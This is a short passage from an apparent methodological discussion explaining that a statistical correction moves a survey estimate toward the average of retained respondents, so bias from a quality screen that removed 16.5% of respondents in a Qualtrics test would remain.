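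The correction also doesn't undo exclusions from the human data. It moves the estimate to the average of the people whose answers the researcher kept. If a quality screen had removed 16.5% of respondents, as in the Qualtrics test, and their opinions differed from those of the rest, the corrected estimate would have the same bias as that average.
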